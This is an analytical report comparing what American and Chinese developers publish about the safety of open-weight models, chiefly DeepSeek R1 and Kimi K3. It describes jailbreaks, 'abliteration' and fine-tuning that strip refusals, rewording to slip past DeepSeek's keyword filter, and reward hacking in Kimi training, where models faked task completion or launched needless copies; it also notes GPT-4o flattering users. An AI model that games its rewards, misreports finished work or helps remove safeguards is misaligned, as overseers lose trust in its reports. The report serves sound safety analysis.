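# Safety documentation of American and Chinese open-weight AI models, and whether China's sets the floor

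## What is being compared, and in what sense could China set a floor?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The weights are the numbers, learned in training, that the model uses to turn an input into an output. Developers usually keep the training data and code private, so the label "open source", often applied to these models, rarely fits. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale of access that runs from models nobody outside the company can use, to models customers reach over the internet, such as Anthropic's Claude 4, to models with public weights, such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, to releases that also include data and code.

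American and Chinese companies both release open-weight models but publish different amounts of safety documentation, meaning any account of a model's risks, tests and safeguards. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of open-weight AI across several jurisdictions, safety practice varies widely across developers and countries, and no common standard governs when or how a company should release an advanced model openly. The developers who publish the least set a documentation floor if others come to treat that amount as enough. Whether Chinese developers have set a floor for American ones depends on how much each side publishes and on whether anyone in the United States treats the Chinese amount as sufficient.

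The question became pressing in January 2025, when DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, released R1. The model performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on a number of benchmarks, and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, suffered the largest one-day loss of market value in American stock market history. By December, Caroline Meinhardt and colleagues judged in Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) that Chinese open-weight models seemed to have caught up with or passed their rivals in both capability and adoption. The American response had begun that summer. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan encouraged open models in July, and in August OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight models since GPT-2 in 2019. Even so, most of the capable open-weight models were still Chinese in September 2026, according to Simon Hedlin's *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key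 to Global AI Safety* (2026). In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that American businesses already use Chinese models widely, and called for an American alternative.

### What release changes

A company that keeps its model's weights private can train the model to refuse harmful requests, filter what users type and what the model produces, monitor accounts for misuse, and repair or withdraw the model when something goes wrong. The company loses control of most of these safeguards when it publishes the weights, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains.

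A developer cannot undo the release of a model's weights, because anyone who saved the files still has them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and after outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, the company restored the earlier one. It cannot withdraw gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, in the same way. That model had more than three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face, a large public repository of models, can delete their copies, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier to casual misuse.

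The developer also cannot see what people do with a model they have downloaded and run on private hardware. In September 2026 it emerged that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and Anthropic said it had banned and reported accounts. CBS News pointed out in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) that Anthropic could do this partly because Claude runs on a closed system that the company oversees.

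Safeguards are also easy to remove. Users can simply leave out filters that sit outside the model. Refusals are built into the weights, so removing them takes a little more work. Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on new examples, can undo them, and so can "abliteration", which strips out a model's tendency to refuse. A search for "abliterated" on Hugging Face brings up more than 8,000 models, according to CBS News. Researchers have tried to build models that resist such tampering. Casper and colleagues estimate that the best defences withstand several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning when a separate team attacks them, and that even an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data seems to work better, but a model that never learned about biological threats can still answer questions about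 them when a user supplies the relevant textbook.

The safety of an open-weight model therefore depends less on how it behaves at release than on what a determined person could make it do. This matters more as open-weight models improve. Bengio and colleagues put them less than a year behind the best closed models on prominent benchmarks, and Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) that the gap in cyber capability is only four to seven months.

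None of this settles whether companies should publish weights. Open weights let researchers study a model without permission and let users keep sensitive data on their own machines. In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit them, arguing that openness helps people find and fix vulnerabilities. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the opposite seemed at least as likely. The companies' argument also suggests a reason to care less about a developer's paperwork, since anyone can test a downloadable model and publish the results. But most outsiders get the weights only when nobody can take them back, so only earlier work can affect the decision to release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) likewise concludes that irreversibility makes "every pre-release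 action all the more important".

### Reports, cards and frameworks

Most of what developers publish about safety appears in four kinds of document, and developers use the names loosely.

A company's technical report describes a model's architecture, training and scores on standard benchmarks. It may contain a long section on safety or none at all. *AI System Disclosures*, from the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, notes that such reports often accompany shorter documents called cards.

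In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed that each trained model come with a short document, the model card, explaining its intended uses and how well it performs for different groups of people, such as by age, sex or skin type. They were concerned with systems used in law enforcement, medicine and employment, not with chatbots that might help someone make a weapon. On Hugging Face, the card is now a text file on the model's page, and the template's section on bias, risks and limitations is optional. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded models on the site. All but two had a card, and about three quarters had safety-specific fields. How much a card covered was associated with who developed the model, while the number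 of downloads explained less than one per cent of the variation.

A system card covers a model together with the filters, monitoring and usage rules around it. With open weights, the company ships only the model. OpenAI titled its 2025 document *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* because other people would build the systems and decide how to keep them safe.

A safety framework is a company-wide policy that lists the dangerous capabilities the company will test for, sets thresholds, and commits the company to certain steps if a model crosses one. OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, tracks biological and chemical capability, cyber capability and AI self-improvement. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Any published test results appear in a separate card or report, and a company can publish a framework without results or the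 reverse.

Developers write most safety documentation by choice. The EU AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act require companies to disclose safety risks, but, as Chae and colleagues note, they apply mainly to models trained with more than 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ computing operations respectively. The US government's testing programme is voluntary, and in August 2026 the White House told leading American companies that it would not cover Chinese open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* (2026). Companies may well look to their competitors for a minimum standard where the law sets none.

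### Seven questions for every release

A one-page model card and a thirty-page model card have little in common besides the name, so a fair comparison has to look at their content. Asking the same seven yes-or-no questions about each release makes any two comparable.

1. Is there a safety section? A passage on risks or safeguards in any of the developer's documents counts. The bar is low. Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often rely on general disclaimers, such as a warning that the model "may generate harmful content", with no account of any test.

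2. Does the developer report refusal tests? These measure how often a model declines harmful requests, sometimes in the face of jailbreaks, which are prompts that people write to get around refusals. They describe the model as it ships. On OpenAI's standard test gpt-oss-120b avoided unsafe output at least 96.7 per cent of the time in every category, and the company still needed other tests to learn what the model could do once its refusals were gone.

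3. Does the developer report dangerous-capability tests? These measure whether a model could help with serious harm, chiefly biological, chemical or cyber attacks. One such test has the model work out why a virology experiment failed; another has it break into a practice computer network. A high score is a warning, even if the model refuses every harmful request. Ordinary coding or science benchmarks do not count unless the developer uses them to assess harm.

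4. Did the developer test modified versions? Here the company plays the attacker. It fine-tunes a copy of the model to comply with harmful requests, gives it further training in a dangerous field, and runs the capability tests again. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats this as necessary for any worst-case assessment of open weights and describes it as uncommon. The reason may lie partly in habit: developers and testers designed most evaluation practices for closed models, as Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, observe.

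5. Did outsiders review the work? Outside experts may test the model themselves or only read the developer's account of its method. Either counts, but hands-on testing is stronger evidence. OpenAI's reviewers for gpt-oss saw a draft paper and unpublished details of the tests, and had a one-hour session in which to question the researchers. Tests that outsiders run on their own after release do not count, however useful they are.

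6. Does the developer explain the decision to release? An explanation connects the evidence to the decision, for example by showing that the model stayed below a threshold in the company's framework. An announcement that lists the model's benefits does not.

7. Was all this public before the weights? "Pre-release" means no later than the day the weights became downloadable, and anything after that is later documentation. People who build products on the model can still use later documentation. Critics of the release cannot, because by then the files are out.

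Each yes or no records only whether a developer published something on that point. A yes doesn't measure the quality of what was published, and a developer that gets a no may still have done the work. Some models also don't need all seven yeses. A developer whose model is too weak to help with an attack loses little by skipping the tests for modified versions, though a sentence explaining why would be welcome.

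### Floor, baseline and contrast

An American company or official can bring up a Chinese model for three different purposes, and a single speech may mix them.

The documentation floor is the argument that American developers may publish little because Chinese developers do. For example, a Texas software company might release a coding model with a two-page card that reports no cyber tests, and its head of policy might defend the omission by saying that the most popular Chinese coding model came out without any and customers did not seem to mind. Evidence that Americans use Chinese models this way would be a statement, in a release post, consultation response, testimony or leaked memo, that gives thin Chinese documentation as a reason to publish less or require less. The common complaint that regulation would burden American companies and spare Chinese ones is similar, but it concerns the burden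 of rules, and a person who makes it may have no view about how much documentation is enough.

A developer using a capability baseline argues that a competitor's model can already do what its own can. Suppose that an American laboratory's new model solves 58 out of 100 virology problems, and a Chinese model that anyone can already download solves 60 of the same problems. The laboratory concludes that its own release would give an attacker nothing new. This is a form of marginal-risk reasoning, which counts only the risk that a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. Evidence of a capability baseline would include a named Chinese model, its results on the same dangerous-capability tests, and a conclusion about release that rests on the comparison. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss compares the model in this way with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.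 A baseline argument can make a release easier to justify, but an honest one also produces documentation, because the developer must run the tests to make the comparison.

The contrast argument cites a Chinese weakness as a reason to adopt, fund or permit American models, on the grounds that they are safer. For example, a senator who wants public money for American open models might tell her colleagues that Chinese models obey harmful requests and come with no test results, and that hospitals deserve something better. She mentions thin Chinese documentation, but as a fault. Real examples are easy to find. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) cites independent tests in which Chinese models proved far easier to jailbreak than American ones. It proposes antitrust protection for American companies that commit to regular open-weight releases, on condition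 that each model first passes an independent risk evaluation.

Two hypothetical cases show how the three differ. If the Chinese developers published two hundred pages of careful safety tests tomorrow, the head of policy in Texas would lose her excuse. The laboratory's comparison would still hold, because the Chinese weights would still be public and no less capable. The senator would have to drop the complaint about missing results but could keep the one about harmful requests. If the Chinese models instead turned out to be poor at virology, the laboratory's argument would fail and the one from Texas would be unaffected.

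In practice, a contrast can become a floor. A company that aims only to be safer than a competitor whose documentation has no safety section can succeed by publishing very little, even if nobody at the company has defended thin documentation. Competition could also thin American documentation without anyone mentioning China, if a company rushing to answer a Chinese release skips some tests. Because no quotation would reveal this, the evidence would have to come from comparing the same company's documents over several years and ruling out other reasons for the change, such as a smaller model or a new law.

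## What have Chinese developers published about the safety of their open models?

DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, have each published safety tests of an open-weight model, but they tested almost entirely different things. DeepSeek found that R1 gave harmful answers to standard jailbreaks about 86 per cent of the time, and published that figure eight months after releasing the weights. Moonshot measured how well Kimi K3 finds and exploits software flaws, and published the results in July 2026 along with the weights.

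### DeepSeek's safety report on R1

DeepSeek first described R1 in a preprint in January 2025. In September, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), with more than seventy pages of supplementary information, including a safety report of about eleven pages. In the report, DeepSeek acknowledges that open release brings a risk of misuse, describes its content filter, and gives results from six public benchmarks, an in-house test, a version of that test in 50 languages, and a set of jailbreaks.

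The filter protects people who use R1 through DeepSeek's official service. After each round of conversation, the service checks the user's message against a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the exchange to another model, DeepSeek-V3, with a prompt containing eleven rules, and V3 judges whether the exchange breaks any of them. The service can then withdraw the answer. The rules deal with subjects from hate speech and pornography to invented phone numbers and earthquake predictions. A single rule against advice on illegal activity covers weapons, controlled biochemicals and hacking, along with gambling and online fraud. DeepSeek prints the full prompt, so anyone who runs R1 can copy it, but only describes the keyword list.

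People who download R1 do not get this filter. DeepSeek therefore reports many of its results both with and without it, and the unfiltered results describe the open-weight model. The results for other companies' models include whatever filters those companies apply, so comparing unfiltered R1 with OpenAI's o1 means comparing a model on its own with a complete product. This makes R1 look worse, but it matches the choice a business faces between downloading R1 and paying for o1.

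With its filter, R1 averaged 95.0 out of 100 on the six public benchmarks, compared with 94.6 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 93.6 for o1. The benchmarks cover subjects such as self-harm, scams, social bias and violent extremism, and one also penalises models for refusing harmless questions. Without the filter, R1's score on HarmBench falls from 89.3 to 35.0, which lowers its average by about nine points. The other companies' models scored between 73 and 84 on HarmBench, the only one of the six for which DeepSeek gives a separate unfiltered score.

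DeepSeek attributes R1's weakness on HarmBench to questions about intellectual property. When asked for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World", R1 writes them out instead of refusing. Reproducing song lyrics harms music publishers but poses little danger to anyone else. However, DeepSeek gives only this example and doesn't break down the HarmBench score by subject, so the report doesn't show how much of the weakness comes from copyright questions.

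DeepSeek's in-house test suggests that copyright does not fully explain R1's unsafe answers. DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in Chinese on each of 28 topics and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120 questions. GPT-4o labelled each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal, and on a sample of the results its labels agreed with human judgements more than 95 per cent of the time. Without its filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2 per cent of the questions, more than any other model in the comparison.

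DeepSeek then made the questions harder to refuse. It collected 2,232 jailbreak templates, attached them at random to the same questions, and counted again.

| Model | Unsafe answers, plain questions (%) | Unsafe answers, jailbreaks (%) | Refusals, jailbreaks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 9.0 | 12.1 | 79.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 26.2 | 21.9 |
| Qwen2.5 (72B) | 13.8 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, no filter | 17.6 | 36.4 | 8.9 |
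| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 30.4 | 57.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, no filter | 25.2 | 85.9 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with filter | 8.5 | 4.3 | 87.3 |

All the models did worse under attack, but R1 without its filter did especially badly, refusing fewer than one jailbreak in fifty. DeepSeek says open models face a more severe jailbreak problem because copies that people run themselves have no filter. The missing filter can't explain most of R1's result. V3 also ran without a filter and shares R1's base model, yet it gave unsafe answers less than half as often. The difference probably comes from the later training that turned the base model into R1.

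Some of DeepSeek's summaries make R1 sound safer than its tables do. DeepSeek writes that R1 does exceptionally well on questions about illegal and criminal behaviour. This is true only with the filter, when R1 gave unsafe answers to 6.6 per cent of them. Without the filter the figure was 28.9 per cent, the worst of any model in the table for that category. DeepSeek also concludes from the 50-language test that even the downloadable version has a "moderate level" of safety, because it scored 74.2 per cent against 75.2 for GPT-4o. That description is hard to reconcile with the jailbreak results one page later.

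The language test's scoring also favours caution over usefulness. A safe answer earned five points, a refusal four and an unsafe answer none, so a filter that refuses often will raise a model's score. R1's score rose to nearly 86 per cent once DeepSeek switched the filter on, close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 88.3. On the in-house questions, the same filter raised R1's refusal rate from 5.6 to 27.3 per cent.

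DeepSeek advises anyone who builds a service on R1 to add a similar filter, with their own rules if they prefer. A hospital or a bank has good reason to follow this advice, but it doesn't stop someone who downloads R1 to get harmful answers. The table row with the 85.9 figure is the relevant one for that case, and DeepSeek deserves some credit for publishing it.

All the results in DeepSeek's safety report on R1 concern whether the model complies with a request, and none measure how much its answers would help an attacker. The report's 28 topics include cybercrime, drugs and threats to national security, but biological and chemical weapons have no topic of their own. A few pages later, DeepSeek compares R1 with V3 on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult exam questions. R1 scores about 90 per cent in chemistry, against 80 for V3, which DeepSeek offers as evidence that training a model to reason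 improves it. A safety evaluation would also test whether that improvement helps someone who wants to make a nerve agent.

The safety report also covers only R1 as DeepSeek shipped it. DeepSeek did not test a copy fine-tuned to remove its refusals, though R1's refusals were so easy to bypass that an attacker would gain little by removing them. A larger omission is that the safety tables have no results for the smaller models DeepSeek made by training versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on 800,000 examples generated with R1. A person could run these models at home, while R1 has 671 billion parameters and needs a rack of expensive hardware.

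### What peer review added

DeepSeek's R1 was probably the first major language model to go through peer review, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025). In response to referees' comments, DeepSeek toned down language that made the model sound human and added details about its training data and safety. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer and one of the referees, welcomed the precedent and argued that without a norm of publishing much of this process, it becomes very hard to evaluate whether such systems pose risks. *Nature* invited other developers to follow in an editorial, *Bring us your LLMs* (2025).

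The referees could not have affected R1's release, and people had downloaded the model 10.9 million times from Hugging Face by the time the paper appeared. DeepSeek could not have published this safety report alongside the weights, because the report includes several benchmark scores taken in April 2025 from HELM, a public leaderboard run at Stanford, and a comparison with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did not exist until February. DeepSeek may have run other tests before January. But a company that built a customer-service tool on R1 that spring could not learn from DeepSeek until September that, without a filter, jailbreaks would get past the model's refusals most of the time.

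Peer review also left the safety work focused mostly on content moderation. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover of Nature?*, published on a Springer Nature site, called the safety evaluation very thorough but objected that it was "all static testing", whereas real attackers adapt. The objection matters little for unfiltered R1, because a fixed list of templates was enough to defeat it, but it matters more for the filter. The 4.3 per cent figure shows that the filter stops jailbreaks of a kind DeepSeek had already collected. An attacker who has read the published rules, and who guesses that only certain keywords trigger a review, can reword the question until nothing does, and DeepSeek did not test this kind of attack.

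### Moonshot AI and the Kimi models

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in two stages. On 16 July 2026 it made the model available through its app and API, and it promised the weights by 27 July. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reported the weights and the technical report as a single release. Outsiders therefore had some days to try the model before the release became irreversible, a chance nobody had with R1's safety results. However, they could not read Moonshot's own evaluation until the weights were out.

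Most people who download a model see its card first. The card for Moonshot AI's K3, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives scores on more than forty benchmarks of reasoning, coding, office work and vision. It has no section on safety, risks or limitations, which is unusual even on Hugging Face, where standards for model cards are modest.

The card mentions refusals once, in a footnote to Moonshot's in-house coding benchmark, which includes some cybersecurity tasks. Moonshot lists how many of the 80 tasks each American model refused or passed to a fallback that answered in its place. The count was 14 for Claude Fable 5, 10 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 3 for GPT-5.5. The footnote has no figure for K3. Moonshot included the counts to make the scores easier to interpret, which is fair, but as a result readers of the card learn more about the safeguards on American models than about those on K3.

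Moonshot's technical report on Kimi K3 is 47 pages long and includes an evaluation of the model's cyber capability, according to *Kimi K3* (2026), a set of study notes by Diogenes / Oratis. *Kimi K3 Review*, on the machine-learning research site Neurohive, describes what Moonshot tested.

In the first of the evaluation's two tiers, Moonshot had K3 look for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could use, in dozens of widely used products such as operating systems, databases, web frameworks and VPN software. Human reviewers checked some of its findings and confirmed roughly 70 per cent of those, including 16 previously unknown vulnerabilities across six projects. Two of the confirmed findings were in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Outside specialists could report such flaws so that they get fixed, but an attacker could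 use one of the two kernel flaws to crash a machine remotely, and the other to gain greater control of a machine he already had access to.

In the second tier, K3 had to write a working exploit, the code that takes advantage of a flaw, from start to finish. All 36 tasks were within human reach, and experts would need an estimated 540 hours to complete them, or about 15 hours each. K3 solved 14, and GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, solved 8. Ten of K3's 14 successes were against ordinary programs, and it did much worse against kernels.

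This is a dangerous-capability test of a kind missing from DeepSeek's safety report on R1. Moonshot promised to repeat the evaluation with each major update. It also called its results a lower bound on what K3 can do, a useful qualification because people who spend months working with a model usually get more out of it than its developer did in a few weeks of testing.

K3 completed nearly twice as many exploits as GLM-5.2, so on this test its release gave attackers something that GLM-5.2 had not. This works against the argument that releasing K3 added little risk beyond that of existing open models. Neurohive does not describe any conclusion that Moonshot drew from this about whether to publish the weights. Moonshot left the best closed models out of the comparison on the grounds that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models refuse cyber tasks, though including them might have made K3 look less alarming.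 The joint assessment by the UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) did include them and placed K3 behind them.

Moonshot's reason for leaving out the American models, that their refusals made them impossible to test, implies that K3 attempted the tasks. Perhaps the version that people can download does so without any persuasion, which would mean that K3 has weak safeguards against cyber misuse. Or perhaps Moonshot tested a copy with its refusals removed, which would mean that it did one of the more demanding things on the list of seven questions. Neurohive's account does not make clear which version Moonshot tested, though Moonshot could have clarified this in one sentence.

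Neurohive's review mentions no refusal tests, no tests involving biology or chemistry, and no attempt to fine-tune K3 for harmful purposes. A review can leave out a short passage, so this is weaker evidence of absence than DeepSeek's safety report, which readers can check line by line.

Moonshot explains its releases in terms of their benefits. In the card, it offers K3's weights "for research, deployment, and further innovation". The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on an earlier model, similarly says that the weights will help future research and practical applications. Neither statement weighs those benefits against any risk. Moonshot could have pointed out that K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so running it takes a large stock of specialised chips. That argument would have been worth making, but attackers with money can rent the chips, and Neurohive expects one of the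 main uses of the weights to be distillation, which means training a smaller and cheaper model on the outputs of a larger one.

Some of the most informative safety material in Moonshot's reports is in the chapters on training, where few people would look for it. It concerns reward hacking, in which a model raises its score in training without doing what its developers wanted. K2.5 can split a job among many copies of itself, and Moonshot rewarded it for doing so during training. Because the model could cheat by launching many copies without dividing the work sensibly, Moonshot also rewarded it for the subtasks that the copies finished. For K3, Moonshot based rewards on what the model had done to its environment, ignoring its claims to have finished, and used a second check that the model could not see. It also moved K3's training into isolated virtual machines, partly because more conventional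 ones crashed when the model behaved aggressively.

Other developers can learn a good deal from these passages about how models misbehave and how to stop them, but the passages are not a test of the finished model. To judge whether K3 will falsely claim to have completed a task, a user would need to know how often it does so in ordinary use after training.

### The two records side by side

The same seven questions apply to what DeepSeek has published about the safety of R1 and what Moonshot has published about the safety of K3. The answers for K3 come from its model card and Neurohive's account of the technical report.

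| Question | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety section? | Yes, about eleven pages | Yes, a cyber evaluation in the report; nothing in the card |
| Refusal tests? | Yes, extensive | None described |
| Dangerous-capability tests? | No | Yes, cyber only |
| Tests of modified versions? | No | None described |
| Outside review? | Yes, by *Nature*'s referees | In part: security experts confirmed two findings |
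| Explanation of the decision to release? | No | Benefits only |
| Public before the weights? | No, eight months later | Yes, with the weights |

DeepSeek published a detailed account of how R1 behaves but nothing about what harm it could help people do, such as whether it has made hacking easier. Moonshot did nearly the opposite, covering K3's potential for harm in detail but saying little about how it behaves. A buyer who wanted to know whether K3 would give a teenager dangerous medical advice would learn more from DeepSeek's report, even though it covers a different model.

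For judging a release that cannot be undone, K3's safety documentation is better than DeepSeek's in its timing and choice of subject. Moonshot tested a capability that remains after someone strips out a model's refusals, and it published the results no later than the weights. DeepSeek's work is better in other ways, because it covers many more kinds of harm, it reports figures with and without a filter, and independent scientists examined it. Neither company reported what a hostile expert could get from its model after further training in a dangerous field, or explained why the risks it had found were acceptable.

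DeepSeek and Moonshot are separate companies with separate habits, so the difference is poor evidence of a trend among Chinese developers. Moonshot may have turned to cyber testing as much because K3 is more capable as because the company's attitude changed. Alibaba and Z.ai also appear in the tables, but only because DeepSeek tested Qwen2.5 and Moonshot tested GLM-5.2. Those results do not show what Alibaba or Z.ai chose to publish.

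Developers also revise their documents, so a reader who wants to know what a developer had disclosed on the day of a release needs the version from that day. Moonshot first posted the technical report for *Kimi K2* (2025) in July 2025 and published a new version the following February. For R1, the difference between the disclosures at release and the later ones is large. An American company that used DeepSeek as its standard in January 2025 could have justified releasing a model without any of the tests in the later safety report. If it had used Moonshot as its standard in July 2026, it would have had to publish at least a cyber evaluation on the day it released the weights.

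## Does little publication in China mean little testing?

DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and to carry out cyberattacks but has not published the results (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). Chinese companies must satisfy the government that a chatbot is safe before they offer it to the public. A company that publishes little may therefore have done more testing than its public record shows. How much this matters depends on what the unpublished tests cover and whether the company tested the version that people download.

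### What companies show the government

The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued in August 2023. Article 17 covers services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which includes most public chatbots. Companies offering these services must register their models with regulators and pass a security assessment before launch. To pass, a company must show that its model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination, deals fairly in commercial settings, respects individual rights, and is adequately transparent and reliable, as Article 4 requires.

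These goals are broad, but in April 2025 the authorities published GB/T 45654-2025, a recommended national standard with concrete criteria for meeting them. Its 31 risk categories fall under content safety, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and service reliability. A company that follows the standard checks its training data, tests the model against numerical thresholds, and keeps monitoring the service after launch.

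Companies send their test results to regulators. Zhang and colleagues describe no duty to publish them, so a customer who looks for them on Hugging Face may find nothing.

It is less clear whether the rules apply to a company that only uploads weights, because they regulate services and a file on Hugging Face may not count as one. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Graham Webster (2026) writes that China has unusually well-developed regulation for AI services hosted in the country, especially on political censorship and monitoring, but that people can in theory run open models on their own hardware.

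Few leading models are likely to avoid review completely, because companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot also offer theirs through apps. But regulators presumably assess an app with its filter on, and in R1's case the filter stopped most jailbreaks. An official could reasonably have approved the app while learning very little about the downloadable model, which comes without the filter.

The filing system helps explain some of what Chinese companies publish. For example, DeepSeek's filter has a rule about earthquake predictions, which makes more sense in a country whose government worries about rumours. Once a company has satisfied the regulator, it gains little at home by publishing the same results, and little abroad by showing how well its model upholds core socialist values.

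The filing system does not explain why dangerous-capability tests are missing. A model could do well under all five headings of the standard and still help someone make a nerve agent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Chinese rules mainly address harmful content and security problems, and they recommend that regulators require evaluations of catastrophic risk. Their recommendation implies that companies do not already have to file such evaluations.

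Chinese officials know about the larger dangers. TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, published a non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and revised it in 2025 and 2026. The risks it covers include weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control over AI. In the 2025 version, TC260 warned that open-source models would make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called this acknowledgment a significant development but found the remedy unsatisfying, since TC260 proposed only to strengthen the assessment of how security flaws spread from open models. TC260's 2025 emergency guidelines recommend that companies monitor their models' inputs and outputs in real time, which they can't do for downloaded weights.

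China's legislature added language on AI risk monitoring to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, but according to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the addition created no new binding obligations for developers.

Government-linked testers have gone further than the law requires. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, reported on fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu (now Z.ai), DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family. It rated two as high risk. It was concerned partly by how often people without professional skills could get a model to produce complete attack code. AI Safety in China reported that a state-backed testing institution later added frontier risks to its safety benchmark. The safety benchmark that the authorities began building in July 2026 is meant to address more ordinary problems, including data leaks and hallucinations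 (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*).

Some testing for dangerous capabilities in China therefore does not appear in any developer's model card. However, tests that a state laboratory runs after a model's release come too late to help the developer decide whether to release it.

### What companies have promised

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. They promised to assess the safety of models and services before release, and to keep testing them afterwards with methods such as red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. According to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Scott Singer, 2025), they also promised to be open about their models' capabilities and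 limitations, and the text includes a line on safety measures for open-source projects.

DeepSeek released R1 the following month. It may well have kept its promise to test the model first, since the promise did not require it to publish anything by a particular date. It was slower to be transparent with the public, publishing its safety report eight months after the release.

Singer compares these commitments with those companies made at an international summit in Seoul earlier in 2024, where Zhipu was the only Chinese signatory. The language is often similar, but only the Seoul commitments include identifying red lines, meaning levels of risk the companies would not accept, and planning what to do on reaching them. Singer suggests that red lines may have seemed too restrictive while the Chinese government was trying to show that it welcomed AI. He also argues that the Chinese promises carry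 more weight than ordinary industry pledges, because a ministry backs the alliance that organised them, and an earlier pledge from the same alliance laid the ground for binding rules on algorithms and deepfakes.

The companies updated their commitments in July 2025, when five more firms signed. The new text calls on them to strengthen their assessment of how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields". Zhang and colleagues read this as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse, but the wording is vague.

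The same month, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published a more exact document, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, as a template for developers to adopt. It has yellow lines, which are early warnings, and red lines, which mark unacceptable risk. When a model approaches a yellow line, its developer should add protections and oversight before continuing. Crossing a red line can lead to restrictions on further development or release. One red line for biology is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents", which developers can check for with named benchmarks of biological knowledge and laboratory skills.

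The framework includes dangerous-capability tests, which the filing rules lack. But it is voluntary, and many of its measures suit only a company that keeps control of its model after release.

### The framework for open weights

Concordia AI and Z.ai tried to solve this problem in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, November 2026). It covers only open-weight models whose capabilities in risky fields approach or match those of the best models available, so it does not apply to a small translation model.

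Tse and colleagues take their red and yellow lines from the second version of the Shanghai framework, which has lines for cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control. They apply the same lines to open models but argue that an open model should count as crossing one at a lower level of capability than a closed model. They use four dimensions to judge the difference.

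- **Deployment environment** is where people use the model and under what oversight. A company that runs a closed service can keep this fairly constant, while downloaded weights may end up in a hospital, a bank or somebody's spare bedroom.
- **Threat source** is who or what could cause harm. The framework describes four groups of people, from ordinary users who copy jailbreaks off the internet to well-resourced actors with computing power comparable to the developer's. A release reaches all of them at once, and they can help each other. A professional team can strip out a model's safeguards and repost it, after which an ordinary user only has to download the result.
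- **Enabling capability** is what the model can do to make a particular harm possible. For open weights, this means the most that a well-resourced actor could get out of the model after fine-tuning it, however politely the original version refuses.
- **Societal resilience** is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm. For example, laboratories that sell DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences. Open models can increase resilience, because defenders can run them too.

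A model crosses the threshold when the first three factors together exceed what the fourth can offset. For example, a model that can help a beginner troubleshoot a failed attempt to grow a virus might be tolerable as a closed service that bans suspicious accounts, in a country where every DNA supplier screens its orders, but it might not be tolerable as a download in a country where no supplier does.

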